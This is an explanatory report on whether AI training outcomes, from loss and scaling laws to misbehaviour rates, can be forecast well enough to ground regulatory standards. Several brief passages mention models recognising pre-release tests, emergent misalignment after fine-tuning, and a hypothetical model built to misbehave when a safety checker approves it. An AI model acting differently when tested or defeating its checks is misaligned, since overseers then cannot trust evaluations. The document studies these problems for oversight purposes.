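# Can the results of AI development be predicted well enough to set standards of good practice?

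## Predicting the results of AI development, and the kinds of standard it could support

A *development choice* is any decision about an AI system's design, training or configuration, such as what data and training methods to use, how long to train the system and how to set up the finished product. Developers can foresee only some of the effects of these choices. The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 experts, found that model behaviour is often hard to predict, even for developers, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

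A standard for how developers build a system is useful only if someone knows what building it that way leads to. A standard for results or testing requires different knowledge, and sometimes less of it.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model a huge body of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as maximising the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The *loss* is the negative of this sum averaged over all the tokens, and it measures the model's average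 error at predicting text. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, expresses the same error on another scale. Pretraining produces a base model, which generally does not yet suit any specific use, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team built six open models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining takes most of the computing power, so the team used small experiments to make the main decisions beforehand. It set the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) by a rule fitted across model sizes, and it chose the mix of data by predicting benchmark scores for the full-size run. A middle stage of training, on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen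 more carefully, increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Developers then adapt the model to particular work. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of sample requests with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. If a task has a checkable result, the scorer can be a program. Politeness, tone and safety have no single correct answer, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use that model's ratings as the score.

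At this stage the K2 Team seems to have relied more on trial and error. When the team applied its mathematics recipe to a late version of the smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. Tests of the largest model after reinforcement learning found gaps, including in handling unfamiliar formats for agent work, and the team added a final round of fine-tuning to close them.

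After training, the developer configures the model by writing standing instructions (the system prompt), setting how much randomness goes into each reply, connecting tools such as search, and adding safeguards such as filters. The developer then runs final checks and releases it. Many companies make only the later choices. For example, a retailer that wants a customer-service assistant can take an existing model, fine-tune it on a few thousand of its own chat transcripts, write a system prompt and put the result on its website.

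### What a forecast can be about

Training affects some of the outcomes that a developer might want to predict more directly than others. It affects loss most directly, because it is designed to reduce loss. Developers already forecast loss with *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's size, data or computation to its loss or another result.

Scores on *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions or writing code, are harder to predict than the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss of successive OpenAI models on an internal test set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest. He adds that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Models with nearly the same loss can also score differently. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company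 Anthropic, replied in December with a comparison reported in a Chinese news article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan explains that large-scale reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal without changing the pretraining loss.

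Besides abilities, a model has *behavioural tendencies*, meaning what it tends to do when it could do several things, such as flatter a user or correct them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured these tendencies with 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. Each question has exactly one misaligned option, and they counted how often the model picked it. They call this a proxy for behaviour in open conversation, and they are right to, because customers talking to the retailer's assistant do not give it four options to choose from.

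How often a released system misbehaves depends on its tendencies and on what people ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that most pre-release tests predict this rate poorly because they cover too little, they do not resemble ordinary use, and models can generally recognise them as tests. Harm is the outcome furthest removed from training because it also depends on how people respond. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that a refund is impossible, the damage depends on whether the customer believes it and gives up, which the model does not determine.

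### When the forecast is made

A forecast made before training has the least evidence to draw on. Chen and colleagues ask for the probability, before training, that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given type of failure. One reason to want such forecasts is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw. Another is that a dataset is cheap to change before anyone trains on it, whereas the researchers describe repairs after training as slow and expensive.

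Developers can monitor a model during training. The K2 Team trained four models of different designs, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, and their loss curves almost coincide once rescaled, so a developer can compare a new run with them. The team also tested its models throughout training to catch abilities that were getting worse.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes *deployment simulation*, which tests a trained model to predict how it will behave once released. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, replaces the older model's reply with one from the new model, and counts how many of the new replies are bad. The result is still a forecast, because users may make different requests of the new model.

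The timing of a forecast matters a good deal for standards. A forecast that arrives after training can inform a decision about release, but it comes too late to help the retailer choose which transcripts to leave out, unless the retailer is willing to train again.

### Ignorance and chance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a framework that distinguishes failures of prediction caused by not knowing enough from those that would remain however much anyone knew. It defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators" of present and future AI systems and their surroundings, meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Its example is six self-driving cars, A to F, which all have the same average performance of 62.5%. Car A's performance depends on how winding the road is and car B's depends on fog, so a passenger who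 knows the route or the weather can judge which trips to avoid. For cars E and F, simple formulas based on fog and how winding the road is hardly help to predict performance.

The formal definition measures *un*predictability:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here v is the actual result, p̂ is a forecaster's probability for it, and S is a penalty that grows as the two diverge. F_b is the set of forecasting methods available within a budget b of data, computing power and time. Q is the average penalty for the best method in F_b. A larger budget can lower Q, so a result that looks unpredictable today may become predictable with a better method.

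Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the forecaster knows this exactly. With squared error as the penalty, the average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, and studying the coin further cannot lower it. If a model picks its words with some randomness, whether one particular reply will be bad is uncertain in the same way. The number of bad replies in a large batch can be much more predictable. If 10 in 100,000 replies are bad on average and the failures are independent, a batch of 100,000 will usually contain between 4 and 16 bad replies. Predictability therefore depends on how fine-grained the question is, and a rule about the rate of bad replies may be workable where a promise about each reply would not be.

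A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so high predictability does not make a system good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for a "validity envelope", the range of conditions in which a forecaster can reliably expect adequate results. For example, the retailer might let its assistant answer delivery questions but send refund disputes to staff. A follow-up, *PredictaBoard* (2025), turned the framework into a benchmark in which an "assessor" estimates the probability that the model will answer each prompt correctly.

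### How to score a forecast

Judging any forecaster starts with the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs across all cases. In Chen and colleagues' test set, fine-tuning brought out the failure in about 22% of cases. Somebody who predicted no failure every time would therefore be right about 78% of the time, without identifying any of the cases where the failure occurred.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On a test set where 22% of the events occurred, always answering 22% scores about 0.17, which is a fairer baseline.

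*AUROC* is the probability that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance of trouble to every dataset that caused it and a 1% chance to every harmless one would have a perfect AUROC, even though the 2% forecasts were far too low.

The natural way to measure error in a forecast rate is *multiplicative error*, the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low. In OpenAI's example, the true rate is 10 in 100,000, so forecasts of 15 in 100,000 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5.

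### Three kinds of standard

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they apply: planning, acting or output. A *design standard* applies at the acting stage and requires or forbids a particular development choice. A *performance standard* applies at the output stage and requires a measured result, but leaves the means to the developer. A *process standard* applies at the planning stage and requires a procedure such as risk assessment, testing, documentation or monitoring. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a US study of safety rules for hazardous industries, gives an example of each: building a pipeline from a specified grade of steel, showing that everyone can leave a building within a set time, and carrying out a threat and risk analysis. It also counts liability after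 the event as a form of regulation.

A design standard for the retailer might ban training on transcripts in which staff misled customers about refunds. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the dataset. But whoever writes the rule needs to know that training on such transcripts makes an assistant mislead customers, and that leaving them out largely prevents it. This must also hold for other retailers, other base models and next year's methods. Coglianese and Lazer found design standards workable where firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that AI meets these conditions. They point out that banning racial variables from training data will not end discrimination if a model can pick up much the same information from zip codes.

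A performance standard might read "false statements about refunds must stay below 10 in 100,000 replies". Whoever writes it doesn't need to know which choices produce that result. US policy has favoured rules of this type since the early 1990s. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that this is because officials expect firms to find cheaper ways to comply when they can choose their own methods.

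The retailer would then have to measure the rate of false statements. About 30,000 test replies without one false statement would give 95% confidence that the true rate is under the limit, provided that customers ask questions like those in the test. If they don't, the test result is only a forecast, and a predicted rate of 8 that is off by a factor of 1.5 could mean an actual rate of 12. Very rare failures are even harder to measure. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for AI with a narrow job, such as assisted braking in cars, and expect more trouble with general-purpose models. The refund assistant is closer to the narrow kind.

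A standard can also fail because it limits a measurement that doesn't predict what people are worried about. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to development based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers can easily compute perplexity, but by Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, capability score 137) before o3, which is more capable.

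A process standard requires the least foresight. An example is "Test the assistant before release, record the results and monitor its replies afterwards." Coglianese and Lazer think the case for such rules is strongest where firms differ widely and results are hard to measure. They describe food-safety rules that require each processor to identify the hazards in its production, find the points where it can remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level, set its own limit at each point and keep records. The rules don't prescribe a particular remedy. Coglianese and Crum want AI regulated in much the same way.

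Some prediction is still necessary. The retailer's tests have to detect the failures that matter early enough for someone to act. The retailer also has to act, which a rule may not require. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry out their plans. The National Academies add that a regulator may lack the expertise to tell a good plan from a poor one.

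Real rules often fall between these types. The Mercatus Center, a US research institute, cites the view that design and performance standards are the ends of a spectrum. A rule requiring the retailer to filter its transcripts until a named test found almost no misleading ones would fall somewhere in the middle.

A forecast can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. If a forecaster ranks risky datasets above safe ones fairly well, the ranking may justify extra testing of the datasets ranked riskiest but be far too weak to justify banning them. The evidence has to establish which outcomes developers can forecast, from what information and with what error, and whether that is enough to support a rule about choices, a rule about results, or only a rule about procedure.

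## What theory says about predicting training

Calculation would be the way to forecast a training run with the least compute. Theory already supplies such a calculation for some *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the parameters' random starting values. Developers such as the K2 Team work these out on small models, but with the usual set-up, copying them straight to a large model is unreliable. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at different widths (the number of units in a layer). The best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold between width 256 and width 8,192.

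### Rescaling a network as it gets wider

The trouble comes from adding up more terms. Take a very small network with one number x going in, n hidden units and one number coming out. Its output is f(x) = (V·U)x, where U holds the n weights into the hidden units and V holds the n weights out of them. In the standard set-up, the entries of U start with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n, which gives an output of sensible size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 turns V into V + θU and U into U + θV, where θ is a number that depends on the example and the error. The output is now

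f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is a sum of n squares that average about 1, so it is about n. If θ is 0.1, the second term is about 26 at width 256 and about 819 at width 8,192. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore far too large for the wide one.

*Maximal update parametrization* changes the starting sizes and learning rates layer by layer. In this example V starts with variance 1/n², its learning rate is 1/n, and the learning rate of U is n. After one step the output is

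f(x) = (V·U + (θ/n) U·U + θn V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U/n and n(V·V) are both about 1, so the two middle terms add up to about 0.2 at either width. The same reasoning gives a rule for each type of layer in a larger network. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a hidden layer's learning rate is inversely proportional to its width, so going from width 256 to 4,096 divides the rate by 16. Networks scaled this way approach a common limit as they widen. *σTransfer* (2026) explains that this is why the best settings carry over.

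Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The new model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings. The comparison is imperfect because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention (the part of the network that relates words to each other) and the new model used higher numerical precision. Despite its lower loss, the new model scored worse than the rerun on one version of a word-prediction test, 74.7% against 77.1%.

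The rule has gaps. Weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, does not transfer, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) argues that weight decay needs its own rule for scaling with width. Yang and colleagues also warn that their method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, which is what the retailer would be doing with its few thousand transcripts. Only experiments support transfer across depth, batch size and length of training. Even for width, the mathematics describes networks in the limit of infinite width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that this does not predict how quickly the best settings stop changing as real networks widen. *μpscaling small models* (2026) mentions only one formal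 proof of transfer, for linear networks.

For standards, the more serious limit is that the rule predicts which learning rate will give a low loss, but not whether the model will flatter users or invent refund policies. Yang and colleagues point to a related puzzle. As networks get wider, the best settings converge while the networks' behaviour is still changing. If the behaviour had converged too, nobody would need to train the large model. A small model can therefore predict a large model's best settings well but its behaviour poorly.

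### How much of training theory can describe

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) survey the theory of *training dynamics*, meaning how a network changes as it learns. They are optimistic, partly because researchers can write down the equation for each step and record every parameter. The main obstacle is the number of interacting parts.

One of the survey's best examples concerns curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from a low point. In real networks, the curvature climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. With a learning rate of 0.01, a developer can predict before training that the curvature will settle near 200. A simple case shows why 2/η matters. Suppose the loss is ½sw², where w is a parameter's distance from its best value and s is the curvature. Each training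 step turns w into (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and one would expect training to diverge. Researchers have since described the whole path of training closely, but only where every step uses the full dataset. The theory for training on random batches is less complete.

Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet reliably calculate from the data and the network's design how fast loss will fall as models grow, so developers have to measure it. They liken their subject to physics, the study of a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say the physics is furthest from the psychology, which is the level that a rule about misleading customers concerns. They expect theorists to solve their list of open problems within about ten years.

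### When use differs from training

Statistical learning theory can bound a model's error rate without describing how training produced the model. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on m cases drawn at random from the same source as the cases it will handle in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within √(ln(2/δ)/2m) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds however complicated the model is, provided the developer didn't use the test cases to build or choose it.

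The guarantee holds only for cases from the same source. Suppose the retailer's assistant errs in 2% of cases that resemble its old transcripts. The retailer then launches a subscription service, and a tenth of questions are now about that. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 times the error rate on subscription questions, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The total is therefore between 1.8% and 11.8%, and testing more of the old questions cannot narrow that range.

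*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer's choices often don't determine what a model does on the new questions, so knowing those choices is often not enough to predict it. A training process is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the training source that the developer set aside for testing. Those models can differ a great deal on other data.

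Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a basic model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate only that difference. Suppose it is 0.1 a day. Then β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 1.1 with D = 1 both fit the early data perfectly, and which fit a computer returns depends on where its search starts. But the standard formula for the peak depends on β × D, which is 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. In a city of a million people, the first fit predicts about 153,000 infected at the peak and the second about 4,300.

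The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British genetic records, each using a different selection of near-duplicate genetic markers. All did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds, and accuracy on the first group only weakly predicted accuracy on the second (a rank correlation of 0.135). Image classifiers that differ only in random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, also perform differently on distorted photographs.

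Underspecification is a separate problem from bad data. A skin-cancer classifier described in the same paper relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. An inspector who saw the photographs could have predicted that, and every model trained on them would tend to share the fault. With underspecification, two retailers could follow the same design standard exactly, using the same data and method, and still get assistants that treat subscription customers differently. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test explicitly for the behaviour they need, using cases unlike the training data. That favours performance standards. Developers can still forecast to some extent, by training several times and estimating how much the results vary.

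### The argument from undecidability

Some writers argue that predicting AI behaviour must fail as a matter of logic. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, illustrate this with a hypothetical perfect checker for safe behaviour. A programmer could write a model that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

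The argument is sound, but it only rules out a procedure that works for *every* program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that a procedure could still settle the question for a particular one. A network that takes inputs of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle, as Melo and colleagues point out, one could check every input. In practice one couldn't, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Running the model in an open-ended loop, as agents do, can make the question undecidable again, but limiting the number of steps makes it decidable.

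Even when exact checking is possible, it can be hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results showing that the time needed to verify even simple properties of simple networks can, as far as anyone knows, grow extremely quickly with network size. As Großmann says, these are worst cases, so they don't mean that every system or property is hard to check.

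Worst cases can be a poor guide to ordinary ones, because even an undecidable question can be easy to answer most of the time. The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will ever halt. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a fast procedure that answers it for almost all programs in one common model of a computer. The procedure works because nearly every random program in that model soon runs off the end of its memory tape. The proof does not work for some other common models, and trained networks are not random programs, so the result offers no reassurance about AI.

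The most ambitious version of the argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change. For any limited testing scheme that accepts correct evidence, some sequence of changes would pass every test while violating the property. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. The proof establishes only that such a sequence exists, not how likely a developer is to meet one, which a regulator would want to know. A product that changes after release should therefore be tested again after each change, though the new version may act before the tests are done.

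These theorems don't rule out forecasting a failure rate, because the retailer can limit the length of its assistant's replies and count the failures in a sample, without proving anything about all possible inputs. Only a standard requiring that the assistant never fail would need such a proof. Training is a finite calculation if the developer fixes the number of steps, so the developer can always find the result by running it. It is still unknown whether a method that takes less computation can predict that result well enough.

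### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely say before training what they expect a model to do. Developers train models first and patch problems later. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's own associations in place. Biderman and colleagues would rather ask why the model developed the behaviour. They see a finished model as a snapshot of the training process, and they think a science of AI has to study that process.

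They propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before:

- *Predict*: forecast a property of the model from its training set-up before the run ends, and ideally before it starts.
- *Intervene*: notice during training that the model is heading somewhere bad, and redirect it.
- *Design*: decide on the properties first, then construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

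Researchers routinely predict a model's loss, but their predictions of nearly everything else are patchy. One of the more advanced areas is memorisation, where a model learns passages of its training text by heart. Partly trained versions of a large model predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do, which supports monitoring models during training. But nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise. Even the simple hypothesis that models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training failed its first test, and researchers confirmed it only after improving their methods.

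Designing a model to have chosen properties is much further off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show the same share of women in each profession as US labour statistics do. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to those statistics does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. A developer could therefore fully comply with a standard requiring representative training data and still end up with a model that produces unrepresentative images.

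They argue that trial and error isn't enough, because it gives little warning of failures and little guidance at the next scale. They also reject the claim that networks are too complex or too random for theory, pointing to genetics and thermodynamics, which deal with chance statistically. They accept that safety work can't wait for a theory and that patches are often necessary. Developers today therefore have much the same tools as before, but a better idea of what to record while using them.

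Biderman and colleagues also distinguish predicting from explaining. Someone can forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by searching through enough settings, without knowing why either works. The difference matters when choosing a learning rate. A curve fitted to past runs would correctly show that wider networks in the standard set-up need a lower rate. But a rate low enough to keep the outputs under control leaves the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, almost untrained. Yang and colleagues explained why, and their explanation led to different rates for different layers.

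A standard can often work without the explanation. Performance standards don't address causes, and a process standard could require the retailer to save copies of its assistant during fine-tuning, test each one and stop if misleading answers become more common. The retailer could do that now, although it might have to guess what to change.

An explanation matters more for a design standard, which also has to hold for later systems. A fitted curve may be enough while new systems resemble the ones it was fitted to. Engineers built aircraft with that sort of knowledge before they had aerodynamic theory. Once the base models or training methods change, predicting results requires either an explanation that still applies or new experiments. A design standard without an explanation should therefore state which models, data and methods its evidence covers, and should not apply to others until someone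 has repeated the experiments on them.

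## Predicting loss and task performance from smaller models

A developer who cannot calculate how a large training run will turn out can train several small models and extrapolate from them. This works best for loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the scaling law that most later work uses:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The five Greek letters are constants, which the developer finds by fitting the formula to the small runs.

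- ε is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next.
- ζ/p^ι is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. If ι is 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts this term by 21%.
- η/d^κ is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training text. If κ is 0.28, doubling the text cuts this term by 18%.

### A worked forecast

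Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, fitted the formula to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They published ε = 1.69, ζ = 406.4, η = 410.7, ι = 0.34 and κ = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, well beyond the fitted runs, these constants give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

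Rounding the exponent κ changes this forecast. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a more exact value, 0.2849, in comments that the DeepMind team had left in the source file of its own paper. With that value the last term is 0.142 and the forecast is 1.92. The difference of 0.02 is more than a third of the gap that the published constants give between this model and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. Rounding multiplies the last term by d^0.0049, so it inflates that term more as the amount of text grows, by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and 15% at 1.4 trillion.

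The original fitting program had also stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again, getting ε = 1.82, ι = 0.348 and κ = 0.366, with a much larger η. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, still close to the original forecast. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the published constants give 1.80 and the new ones 1.88. No model of any size could reach 1.80 under the new fit, because it is below the new estimate of ε.

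The new constants are uncertain too, because reading losses off a colour scale is accurate only to about 0.01. But the two fits show why a formula can describe existing runs well and still forecast badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula fits Hoffmann's full dataset well, but that its forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target grows.

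### Two contradictory rules for dividing compute

Training takes roughly 6 × p × d arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. To find the best split, one can replace d with the budget divided by 6p and look for the p that gives the lowest loss. The answer is the point where

ι × ζ/p^ι = κ × η/d^κ

If ι and κ are nearly equal, the size term and the data term should be nearly equal too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best number of tokens per parameter then hardly changes with the budget, so model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

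Two years before Hoffmann's paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a different rule, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of training text grows as compute to the power 0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, both would grow tenfold.

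Developers followed Kaplan, mostly by making models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's published constants, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four subjects, including formal logic.

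Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's rule was wrong because of how his team lowered the learning rate during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method one step at a time, recording how fast the best model size appeared to grow with compute. (Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before his team applied a correction that brought it to 0.73.)

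| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann suspected, explained very little of the discrepancy, since changing it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises gradually, mattered more. Kaplan's team used the same long warm-up for every model, and small models needed extra text just to get past it. This exaggerated how much text small models need, so the need seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. Leaving out the last layer's compute also distorted the results most for small models, because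 that layer accounts for about 90% of the compute in the smallest and 10% in the larger ones. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar diagnosis by simulating Hoffmann's study at small scale without the embedding parameters, which gave exponents close to Kaplan's.

A design standard written in 2021 would have set the wrong rule. The best evidence then favoured training very large models on relatively little text, and Kaplan's loss trends were smooth over several orders of magnitude. Under such a standard, training Chinchilla would have been bad practice, although it was more capable than Gopher and took less compute to run.

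Replacing Kaplan's rule with Hoffmann's would still not have settled how much text to train a model on. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers now train small models on far more text because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a small model is cheaper to run. The best ratio may also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that for Gopher's budget Hoffmann's methods recommend 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another, though the two figures also come from different fitting methods.

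A performance standard that required a certain loss would still have worked, because it leaves developers to decide how to split compute between model size and training data. A process standard could have exposed the mistake if it had required a direct test at a larger scale. Hoffmann and colleagues ran such a test. They trained models of 2.8 billion and 4.7 billion parameters with the same compute, and the smaller model, which their rule favoured, performed better. Requiring developers to state their uncertainty would have helped less, because they can underestimate it. From the fitted formula, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that their exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would take about 600,000 training runs.

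### How small the models can be

Kaplan's mistake suggests that very small models are poor guides to larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main problem is poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked the laws on models of 67 million and 134 million, and tested them on one of 268 million. At each size they tried many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

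With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the researchers still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other improvements to the method, such as lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, made the forecasts more precise, but a recognisable law appeared without them. The way the researchers counted parameters made little difference.

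Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would find a combination that good about 28% of the time for the smallest model and 73% of the time for the larger one. A developer who tries only a few settings at each size will make the small models look worse than they are, and so get the slope of the curve wrong. Maximal update parametrization rescales settings found on a small network for use on a wide one, but the developer must still find good settings for the small network.

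This thorough tuning is feasible because small models take little compute to train. A single run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size.

Tuning doesn't remove the statistical limits. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the estimates of ε varied widely. At large enough scales, the size and data terms almost vanish, so the forecast is little more than an estimate of ε, the constant that is hardest to estimate from small models.

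Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. One design, pre-norm, did better at every size they explored. When each design was allowed its own ε, the fitted curves eventually crossed and the other design was predicted to do better. When both shared one ε, pre-norm stayed ahead. The data were not sufficient to show which assumption was right, so they preferred pre-norm because it did better near the measured sizes and was easier to tune. Their successful test was also a modest extrapolation, by a factor of eight, from 34 million parameters to 268 million.

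A standard could reasonably require developers to choose an architecture based on well-tuned small training runs. It should also require them to report how many settings they tried and how far they extrapolated, because a smooth curve doesn't show either.

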